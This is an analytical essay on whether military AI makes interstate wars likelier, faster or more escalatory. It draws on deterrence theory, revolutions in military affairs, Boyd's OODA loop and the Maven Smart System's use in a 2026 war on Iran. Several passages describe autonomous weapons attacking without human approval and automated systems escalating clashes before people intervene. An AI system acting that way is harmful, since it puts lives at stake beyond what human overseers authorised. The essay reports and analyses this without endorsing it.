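# Artificial intelligence and war between states: how it could change war initiation, attack and escalation

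## What is claimed about AI and war between states

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide weapons, to pick out targets and to sort intelligence for commanders. Some researchers, officers and funders argue that these uses will make wars between states more common and more dangerous. They often put this as a single claim. It is really three, and each can be true while the other two are false:

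- States will start wars more readily, either because a government chooses to or because a machine acting on its behalf opens fire.
- Attacks will unfold faster, with less time between the order and the first strike, or between finding a target and hitting it.
- Conflicts will escalate sooner or further, growing more violent or spreading more widely than they otherwise would.

The claim draws on two older sources, deterrence theory and the literature on revolutions in military affairs. Deterrence theory concerns when an attack looks worthwhile to the state considering it. According to the literature on revolutions in military affairs, which emphasises speed and information, new technology can change how armies fight once they reorganise around it. Much of the confusion comes from treating a conclusion about how quickly armies can fight as a conclusion about how often they will fight.

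### Why faster does not mean more likely

An invented border crisis shows how software could speed up an attack without making it more likely. Norland and Sudland both claim a mountain pass. Sudland's soldiers have occupied a hut on Norland's side, and Norland's cabinet is considering an attack. Suppose Norland attacks in one in ten such crises, and its army needs three days to get from the cabinet's order to the first strike. Norland then buys software that cuts the three days to three hours. If the cabinet wants the pass no more than before and expects the same losses and the same chance of winning, it still attacks in one in ten crises, but the first strike comes sooner after the order.

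Suppose Sudland buys the same software and can reinforce the pass before Norland's troops reach it. An attack looks futile, and the rate falls to perhaps one in twenty. Suppose instead that each air force can destroy the other on the ground within three hours, and both cabinets know it. Neither dares to wait for a mediator, and the rate rises to one in five. The same gain in speed can therefore leave the likelihood of war unchanged, reduce it or increase it.

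The expected number of wars is the number of crises multiplied by the chance that a crisis turns into a war. Faster attacks affect it only if they change one of those two terms, so anyone who argues that they lead to more wars has to explain how they do that. Technology can also change a term without adding speed. For example, a slow drone that is cheap enough to lose might raise Norland's one-in-ten chance.

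### Deterrence and crisis stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to be worse off for it. Sudland could fortify the pass so heavily that an assault would fail, which is deterrence by denial. It could also threaten to bomb Norland's power stations in return, which is deterrence by punishment. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the US Air Force, Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues (2008) consider punishment less reliable than denial in a limited conflict, because an enemy that cares more about the outcome will tolerate more damage and may doubt that the other side would carry out the threat. They advise backing threats of punishment with visible means of denial.

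Deterrence depends on whether the attacker believes that war would be worse than its other options. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941, although war looked dangerous, because its other options looked worse. Convincing an attacker could be particularly difficult when a defender's strength depends on AI, since outsiders can count tanks but cannot easily judge the quality of software.

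Crises strain deterrence. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes a crisis as a state between peace and war in which opponents threaten, move forces and negotiate at the same time, and routine military preparations can undercut diplomacy. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Cold War experts also called this first-strike stability, and a talk published by the American Physical Society (APS, 2017) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". According to Powell in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, stability can fail when striking first brings an advantage and war already seems likely enough that a first strike looks like the least bad option, even to a government that expects terrible retaliation.

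Such a strike is a pre-emptive attack: the attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. In a preventive attack, the attacker expects the enemy to grow stronger over the longer term and prefers to fight now. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) treats Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the model of pre-emption and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility as a classic case of prevention. Both kinds of attack become more attractive as the threat looks more certain and the advantage of striking first grows. Even a large military advantage may not be enough. In October 1973 Israel decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt because of the likely political damage. The study calls pre-emptive attacks "quite rare", which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that AI will cause many of them.

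### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Morgan and colleagues add that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A small change may therefore count as escalation even when more bombing of the same kind may not. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

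The standard picture of escalation as a series of steps comes from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose book *On Escalation* (1965) set out a ladder of 44 rungs. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends at "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, puts the first use of nuclear weapons at rung fifteen, with almost thirty ways of using them after that. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, Kahn called the ladder a list of options and wrote that none of the many paths from a minor crisis to all-out war was inevitable.

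Lo, Ng and Lo, in *Reconstructing the Ladder*, point out that Kahn's ladder has no rung for a border skirmish, which is how the war between Norland and Sudland would begin. Kahn left it out because the United States and the Soviet Union had no long, hard-to-police border between them. Morgan and colleagues have a more basic objection. Climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas states can escalate without meaning to. They prefer the image of people crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

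That objection matters because escalation comes about in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

- Deliberate escalation is a choice. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to gain a decisive advantage over Britain, and helped bring the United States in against it. The remedy is deterrence.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act that crosses a line its author did not see. In 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea, Washington dismissed the chance that China would intervene, and China did. Threats are no help here, since nobody has chosen to escalate; each side needs to know where the other's lines are.
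- Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night. Training, clear rules and firm control of one's own forces reduce this risk without removing it.

Military AI could play a part in all three kinds of escalation. A drone that fires because of a fault causes accidental escalation. The escalation is inadvertent if the drone fires as its commander intended, but at something the other side unexpectedly regards as off limits. Morgan and colleagues accept the near-axiom that people escalate, not weapons, but add that faster, longer-ranged and deadlier weapons let a force cross thresholds sooner. That supports "sooner" in the third claim more than "further", because how far escalation goes also depends on whether anyone chooses to stop.

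### Where AI enters

AI can control weapons that act alone, find targets for people to strike (as Israeli systems did in the war in Gaza), and advise leaders on whether to go to war. Most of the debate concerns weapons and targeting. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) call for more attention to the decision to go to war, which they think AI could affect in two ways. The first is automated self-defence, in which a machine's response to a cyber attack, or a clash between uncrewed submarines or aircraft, effectively starts a war. The second is decision-support systems, software that analyses information and proposes options while a person formally decides. Such software already influences these decisions indirectly, through intelligence work. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role "imminent and inevitable", which is a strong claim given that they infer it largely from the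 spread of AI in other fields and from military competition.

A second distinction is how much the person still does. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, instead reserves "autonomous" for systems that can learn and adapt, and calls remotely controlled or pre-programmed ones "automated". What the person does seems the better test for questions of war and escalation, because a machine that cannot learn can still start shooting.

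Weapons of this sort are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it), searches an area for radars whose positions were unknown at launch and attacks them without further instruction. It does not need machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Automation on warships is also older. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the automated Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis did not act as an autonomous weapon, because the crew launched the missile, but their presence did not prevent the error.

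Machine learning has widened the range of targets for loitering munitions. According to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, these weapons had gone from targeting radars to targeting armoured vehicles and even particular people, and there were at least 24 models in 16 countries. It was hard to establish how many had attacked without human approval, because governments and manufacturers tend to be vague about it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that "human in the loop" is losing its meaning. The term once implied hands-on remote control, but it now also covers a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why.

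### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue for the first and third claims: replacing soldiers with machines makes attacking politically easier, so conflicts start more easily and may then escalate. They stress that this doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The argument predates their paper, which cites work from 2011 on how invading is politically easier when fewer of the attacker's own soldiers die. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, puts less weight on this argument and more on hurried decisions, accidents in complex systems and automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's output. The paper on The Forge combines both lines of thought, arguing that leaders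 take more risks when no crew is in danger, that an enemy may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack, and that automated command leaves less time for restraint. Erskine and Miller, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), are more guarded, expecting AI to influence decisions to go to war but describing benefits as well as risks.

Doubters mostly dispute the first and third claims, not the one about speed. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft, which suggests that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis. A 2019 case described in The Forge partly fits this reading. After Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone, President Trump ordered a strike, then called it off and turned to cyber attacks. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that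 few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This historical record is good evidence against the idea that states stumble into war by accident. It is weaker evidence about wars that leaders choose because machines have made them seem urgent or likely to bring few losses, and it includes few encounters between machines that could fire without human approval.

### The causal routes

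Eight routes could lead from military AI to changes in how wars start, unfold and grow, and several of them could also make war less likely:

- Software that finds targets and plans strikes could shorten the time an attack takes.
- AI could help attackers more than defenders, or the other way round, and so change how promising an attack looks.
- Replacing soldiers with machines could make war cheaper, which alters the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.
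- Fear of losing its forces to a sudden blow could push a government to strike first in a crisis.
- A state might attack preventively to keep a rival from gaining advanced AI.
- Automated systems on opposing sides could react to one another and escalate a clash before people intervene.
- Advice from AI could draw leaders towards force, or alert them to dangers they had missed.
- Automated retaliation could make a threat more believable and so deter an attack, while adding a way for war to begin by mistake.

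## Revolutions in military affairs and their assumptions about speed and information

People once expected much the same of satellites, guided missiles and computer networks as they now expect of military AI. These expectations draw on the theory of revolutions in military affairs, which are changes in warfare that come when armies reorganise around new technology. The theory is mainly about who wins and how quickly. It can also affect whether wars start, chiefly by changing how likely governments think they are to win.

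### From Soviet theory to the Gulf War

The idea of a revolution in military affairs began with Soviet officers who feared it would work against them. In the 1970s the Soviet army planned to win a war in Europe through superior numbers, sending successive waves of forces against NATO. The United States was developing ways to find and hit the later waves far behind the front, including a project called Assault Breaker. Soviet theorists concluded that a "military-technical revolution" had begun. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, quotes a 1984 forecast by Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff. He expected the new technology to make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

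The Soviets called the new combination of sensors, computers and long-range missiles a reconnaissance-strike complex. The sensors find targets, the computers match weapons to them and the missiles hit them, with little delay between steps. Today's AI targeting systems follow the same design.

In Washington, Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American military strength with that of rivals. Marshall thought the Soviets had understood better than the Americans what American engineers had started. He also saw a use for their anxiety: his office favoured more spending on such weapons partly to deepen it. In 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to judge whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, an assessment that first circulated in July 1992, concluded that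 they were, and that the revolution was still in its early stages. He named four components, which the German victory over France in 1940 illustrates:

- Technological change: better engines, aircraft and radios.
- Military systems: tanks and aircraft that put those advances to use.
- Operational innovation: the blitzkrieg, in which fast-moving tanks and aircraft break through together.
- Organisational adaptation: the panzer division, a new kind of unit built to fight that way.

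A military revolution needs new technology, new systems that use it, new ways of operating and organisational change. In *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 essay in The National Interest, Krepinevich pointed out that British and French armoured forces roughly matched Germany's in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Only the Germans had worked out how to use them together and built the units to do it, and France fell in six weeks. The phrase "military-technical revolution" later gave way to "revolution in military affairs" because readers kept assuming that the revolution was only about technology. "Revolution" refers to the size of the change, which can take decades.

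The 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition routed Iraq's army, persuaded many people that the revolution had arrived. Krepinevich was more cautious, because the United States had needed nearly six months to link its systems together and had struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles or to tell which targets it had destroyed. By 1994 he argued that the war did not qualify as a revolution, since American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or created major new organisations. They had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as over Southeast Asia in 1972. He compared the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British massed tanks as later armies would, but no one yet knew how to exploit a breakthrough.

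Soviet theorists of this period expected warning times to shrink and thought that a defender who waited for the first blow would be increasingly likely to lose. They concluded that defence might have to begin with a pre-emptive strike. Krepinevich reported this view without endorsing it. Conventional missiles prompted the Soviet concern, but it is almost the same as today's worry that AI could make crises less stable.

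### Boyd's cycle and network-centric warfare

The theory's ideas about speed come mostly from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who flew in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 outperformed the American F-86 in several respects, but the F-86 pilots won most of their fights. Boyd came to believe they won because they could assess a situation and respond to it sooner.

John Boyd divided each decision into four steps. A pilot observes what is happening, orients (uses training and experience to make sense of it), decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Soldiers call this the OODA loop, after the initials. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides from 1987 that Air University Press published in 2018, contains the advice that made him famous, which is to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries"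 in order to win.

Suppose one pilot needs four seconds for a full cycle and the other needs eight. By the time the slower pilot acts on what he saw, the faster one has moved twice and is no longer where the slower pilot is aiming. Boyd thought this would wear down the slower pilot's mind as well as deprive him of his shot. An opponent who cannot form an accurate picture of events becomes confused, and both overreacts and underreacts to events that seem both menacing and ambiguous.

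Boyd's method is meant to make an opponent overreact to ambiguous threats. This helps a pilot win a dogfight, but it is one of the most dangerous things a government could do to an opponent in a crisis between nuclear powers. The overreaction that the method is designed to produce could itself escalate the conflict.

Network-centric warfare applied the same thinking to entire armed forces. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski set it out in 1998, borrowing from the retailer Wal-Mart, which shared sales data from its tills with suppliers in real time. He later headed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a booklet the office published in 2005, sets out the reasoning. Networks help units share information, which gives them a better common picture of the battle. That picture lets units coordinate among themselves and speeds up command, which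 makes missions dramatically more effective. The office called this a working hypothesis, but it was already reorganising American forces around it.

Sceptics noticed early that the chain did not explain what it was for. Smith's *Network-Centric Warfare* (2001) observed that many accounts promised to "get inside the enemy's OODA loop" without making clear what the network brought to war. Four assumptions fill that gap, and each reappears in current writing about AI.

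### Do faster decisions win battles?

The Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare*, from the early 2020s, states the first assumption most confidently, treating decision speed as the most important factor in victory. On this view, a remotely piloted aircraft has no chance against one flown by AI, because no human operator can keep up. That is plausible for a duel between aircraft, where the aim is clear and seconds matter.

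Even the air war supports Boyd's theory less strongly than the popular account suggests. Estimates of how many MiGs were lost for each F-86 in Korea range from under four to ten. In Vietnam the American ratio fell to about one for one, though nobody suggests that American pilots had become slower thinkers. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, points to patchy radar coverage, rigid tactics and the Sparrow missile, which succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time. The US Navy's results improved dramatically after it opened its Top Gun school in 1969. Better training probably made pilots quicker, which fits Boyd's theory, but quicker decisions could not make the missiles more reliable.

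Boyd put less weight on raw speed than many of his followers do. He came to regard orientation as the most important part of the cycle, and Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, explains that by "rapidity" Boyd also meant knowing when to slow down. Suppose Norland's headquarters uses AI to cut its cycle from twelve hours to six, but the software mistakes Sudland's inflatable decoys for tanks. Norland would then waste missiles on the decoys twice as fast. A writer for JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, also criticizes how the cycle is used, arguing that it came from a setting with few inputs and has become an easy, superficial way to talk about AI and speed.

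Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, offers the most developed alternative. In *Military Power* (2004) he found that since 1900 the larger force had won about 60 per cent of the time, and the more technologically advanced force only about half. These counts are crude because they reduce whole armies to a single score. He argues that battles are decided by force employment, the way an army uses its people and weapons. Since 1918 competent armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, hiding, firing to keep the enemy's heads down while they move, and combining infantry, tanks and artillery. As weapons improve, armies that do this badly lose more soldiers, while those that do it well still present few targets.

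This gives a different reading of the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Iraqi crews often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand gave no protection and showed American gunners where to aim. Biddle argues that advanced technology and Iraqi mistakes each magnified the effect of the other, and that the same technology would have achieved much less against a skilled enemy. In 2023 he compared tank losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars and came to a similar view, that the changes were evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Drones have since become far more numerous there and make hiding harder, so the war is now a tougher test of his theory than any he had used.

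### Does more information remove uncertainty?

World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* says network-centric warfare appealed because it promised to end the "fog of war", the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that commanders never see clearly. In Afghanistan and Iraq, however, American headquarters in Kuwait and Qatar received so many reports that staff could not sort them in time, and the reports were often duplicated, ambiguous or contradictory. The Hudson Institute article optimistically concludes from this that the theory was sound but lacked the necessary processing power, which AI now supplies.

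That reply is fair for overload, but some uncertainty comes from things no sensor has recorded, and some from an enemy trying to mislead. Raska warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of differing reliability each produce their own version of events and commanders have to work out which to believe.

Jon Lindsay takes the objection further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that commercial AI succeeds because business gives it plentiful data, stable rules and broad agreement about the goal. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes because maps are standardised and it has records of many earlier trips. Wars are rare, each has peculiar features, and the people involved disagree about what they want, sometimes within the same government. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that an economist and a computer scientist proposed for successful machine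 learning, and finds that war makes nearly all of them hard to meet. The easiest to meet is tolerance of error. Another is that the thing the machine learns must not change quickly, a condition that AI will undermine if it does speed up war.

He finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the project in the 1980s, argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, that the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before its first use. The war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs.

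Parts of Lindsay's argument are already out of date. He described AI as automated prediction and doubted that it could handle long chains of reasoning or draw on wide background knowledge, but language models now do both. A system that reasons well should also cope better with surprises than the software Parnas had in mind. But it still cannot learn from wars that have not happened, and an enemy can still feed it false data. Lindsay accepts that AI is effective in more routine military work, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, and in some well-defined combat tasks.

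A state may also learn more about an enemy's weapons without learning whether the enemy would keep fighting. Norland could know the position of every Sudland tank and have no idea whether Sudland's government would fight on after losing them. Sudland's willingness to fight on usually matters more than the position of its tanks when Norland is deciding whether to start a war.

### Does winning battles win wars?

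The Office of Force Transformation's booklet cited the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence of "highly effective" networked operations. This is defensible for the opening weeks, since American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly in 2003. By the time the booklet appeared, however, they were fighting an insurgency in Iraq that the early victory had not prevented, and in Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Germany fared even worse after its much-admired victory over France in 1940, and went on to lose the war completely.

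Lindsay gives a reason why AI might widen this gap. War settles disputes partly by showing how much each side will suffer to get its way. A government that sends machines to fight shows that it can kill but reveals little about whether it would accept deaths of its own. Its opponent may try to find out, for example by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots or dragging it out. Quick tactical victories could then lead to longer conflicts in which civilians suffer more. Lindsay's main evidence for this prediction is the record of American drone campaigns, which mostly involved armed groups rather than states.

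### Does the leader keep its lead?

Krepinevich surveyed seven centuries of military history and found that, since Napoleon, no state had kept a long monopoly on a military revolution. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first all-big-gun battleship, in 1906, but German shipbuilding had partly offset the advantage by 1910. France did much of the early work on submarines, but Germany used them to devastating effect. The Soviet T-34 tank of the Second World War drew on an American design from the 1920s, while the US Army went to war with the inferior Sherman.

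AI looks likely to spread at least as fast. Krepinevich noted that the technology behind military revolutions often comes from civilian industry, which makes it hard to keep from rivals. Raska describes commercial AI already helping smaller states and armed groups to challenge established powers. Rivals find the organisation harder to copy than the technology. French commanders saw the blitzkrieg in Poland in 1939 but failed to adapt before it reached them.

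A short lead can nonetheless be decisive if a war is fought during it. Admiral Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval build-up, was alarmed by Britain's four-year lead. A brief lead could therefore be more dangerous to peace than a secure one, because it encourages a preventive attack.

### Is AI a revolution in military affairs?

Analysts who apply the four components to AI have reached different conclusions at different times. In the early 2020s an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that no revolution had yet taken place in the United States or China. The technology was advancing quickly but unevenly, and many systems failed in conditions they had not been trained for. The armed forces had a wide range of AI projects, but few were mature. Neither country had changed its military organisation because of AI, and their plans for fighting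 still relied on familiar methods such as long-range strikes. The most likely exception was "intelligentization", a Chinese concept in which AI helps to dominate an opponent's perception and psychology, but it was still an idea about the future. The analyst proposed signs to watch for, including reliable ways to test military AI and new official doctrine.

In 2023, Lindsay doubted that AI was a separate revolution. He saw it as one more stage in the armed forces' long and troublesome dependence on information technology, and expected it to increase their need for skilled people.

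By April 2025 Raska was describing an AI-enabled revolution in military affairs as already taking shape. He cited Ukrainian commercial drones that identify and locate enemy positions on their own, even where satellite navigation fails. He also said advanced armed forces were adopting such methods selectively, which falls short of the wholesale change Krepinevich required.

CSET's assessment of the technology is now out of date, because AI systems have become far more capable and can work through long tasks with little help. This satisfies the framework's first component. There is less evidence for the others. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, which is the kind of reorganisation the framework describes, but it resulted more from cheap drones than from AI.

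### Quick victory and the failure of deterrence

The theory of military revolutions bears on deterrence because deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that deterrence between non-nuclear forces usually fails when leaders expect a quick victory with few losses, and usually holds when they expect a long war of attrition. He placed plans to seize a limited piece of territory between these two cases.

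His account of 1940 shows how much a plan can affect the decision to attack. Hitler wanted to attack in the west in the autumn of 1939, but his generals resisted because they expected the existing plan to bring only partial success, followed by a long war. Their resistance faded after a new plan, a thrust through the Ardennes forest, offered a way to win quickly, though Germany's equipment had changed much less than its leaders' expectations.

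Suppose Norland values the mountain pass at 10 and the status quo at 0. A quick victory would bring losses of 2, for a net gain of 8. A long war would bring losses of 24 and leave the pass in Sudland's hands. If *p* is the chance of a quick victory, the expected result of attacking is 8*p* − 24(1 − *p*), or 32*p* − 24, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75.

The cabinet at first puts the chance at 0.5. Attacking then has an expected result of −8, so it does not attack. After an impressive briefing on AI, it raises its estimate to 0.8, the expected result becomes +1.6, and it attacks. If the software has in fact changed nothing, the true chance is still 0.5, and a false belief has led Norland to start a war with an expected result of −8. Conversely, an unbiased simulation that lowered an overconfident cabinet's estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 would prevent the attack.

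In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often have a theory of rapid victory that rests partly on new technology. He compares a future state with an edge in AI to Germany in 1914, whose leaders trusted their railways, their industry and the Schlieffen Plan to defeat France quickly before they turned on Russia. Germany instead lost after four years of war and about ten million deaths. O'Hanlon thinks AI could be especially tempting because it speeds up attacks on command systems and so might seem to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start of a war.

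The comparison is more useful as a warning than as evidence. Historians still argue about how confident German leaders were in 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had warned of a long and exhausting struggle, and fear of Russia's growing strength also pushed Berlin towards war. O'Hanlon also draws his examples from wars that happened, among them Vietnam, Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022, so they cannot show how often leaders expected an easy victory but did not go to war. Some of these examples have little to do with new technology. He attributes Vladimir Putin's mistake in 2022, for instance, to the easy seizure of Crimea eight years earlier.

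Military revolutions have also happened without the wars one might expect from this argument. Krepinevich noted that the world's navies went from wood and sail to steel and turbines without needing a war to convince them. Nuclear weapons changed warfare even more radically, yet many observers concluded that their only use was to deter. This fits Mearsheimer's reasoning, because few leaders could look at a nuclear arsenal and imagine winning without heavy losses. AI is more likely to encourage hopes of such a victory, since much of its military appeal lies in striking faster and losing fewer soldiers.

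## How AI speeds up attacks

The claim that AI makes attacks faster has better evidence than the claims about war initiation and escalation. Much of that evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In an attack, an armed force collects images and signals, combines them, picks out and ranks targets, chooses a weapon for each, approves the strike, carries it out and checks the damage. Soldiers call these steps the targeting cycle or "kill chain", and they closely resemble Boyd's OODA loop. AI has shortened some steps much more than others.

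### The targeting cycle in the Maven Smart System

American headquarters run much of this cycle on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

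Before Maven existed, sensors were already producing more material than analysts could review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its satellites' images. AI now goes through such material first and flags objects of interest, which analysts then check. An out-of-date image can still mislead software as easily as it misleads a person.

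Staff then have to combine the sources, a step called fusion. In 2024 Maven drew on 179 of them at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, and showed the results on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Fusion may be where Maven saves the most labour, and much of the saving comes from ordinary data engineering. Staff are still delayed when data never reaches the system. CSET found that the main obstacle in ammunition resupply and air mission planning was access to data, because much of it sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

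Computer vision draws yellow boxes around possible targets in drone video and satellite images. Language models are a more recent addition. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could use Anthropic's Claude within Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, but a correct label can still lead to a bad strike, because identifying a vehicle does not establish who is inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected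 his claim.

Once staff have chosen a target, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. But the American process for planning each day's flights takes 72 hours, so a target that software finds in seconds may have to wait unless commanders have kept aircraft in reserve. CSET thinks AI could shorten this process.

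People still approve the strikes, at least officially. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But the number of targets limits how long they can spend on each one. If ten officers are on duty around the clock and together have to approve 1,000 targets in a day, each target gets about fourteen minutes of one officer's attention. Planners review many targets before a war begins, which eases the pressure on the first day, but new lists keep arriving during the fighting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that software also helps to estimate civilian harm, and that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

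Human approval also depends on policy, which can change. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop terms that restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon did not want a supplier's contract to decide whether people stay in Maven's approval step, but this does not mean that it planned to remove them.

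AI saves less time in the strike itself. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so it needs nearly an hour to reach a target 800 kilometres away, however quickly staff chose the target. But AI can help aircrews survive. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to cockpits from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds.

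According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. Judging whether a building has collapsed is easier than judging whether the enemy has lost something it needed, or whether civilians were inside. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, stresses the importance of this assessment in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026). In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat the same error faster, and a force that does not check its results cannot learn from them.

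### What the numbers compare

The best-known comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting team of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a hundredfold saving in labour, not a hundredfold gain in speed. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and some of the saving may come from two decades of other improvements in computing.

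There is less evidence on speed itself. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, targeting becomes fifty times as fast, but an attack would speed up by much less.

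Suppose Norland takes ten hours to get from spotting a target to confirming its destruction. Analysis and planning take six hours, and approval, flight and damage assessment take four. Software that makes analysis and planning fifty times as fast cuts the six hours to about seven minutes. The whole cycle still takes a little over four hours, so Norland is only about 2.4 times as fast as before. To get much faster, it has to shorten the remaining steps, and an officer's approval is easier to speed up than a missile's flight. Faster analysis therefore creates pressure to shorten human review, even if nobody intends to weaken it.

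The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of its campaign. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. RUSI says more cautiously that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history. The first day of a campaign is also an unusual test of speed, because planners can prepare the target list long in advance. The number of targets a force can hit that day also depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles it has in place.

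The longer count is a better guide to the pace during the fighting. On 8 April the White House reported more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Cooper had reported 5,500 on 11 March, the twelfth day, so the rate fell from about 460 a day to about 290 over the remaining 26 days. Something other than the speed of the software probably limited the pace, perhaps a shortage of obvious targets, aircraft or weapons.

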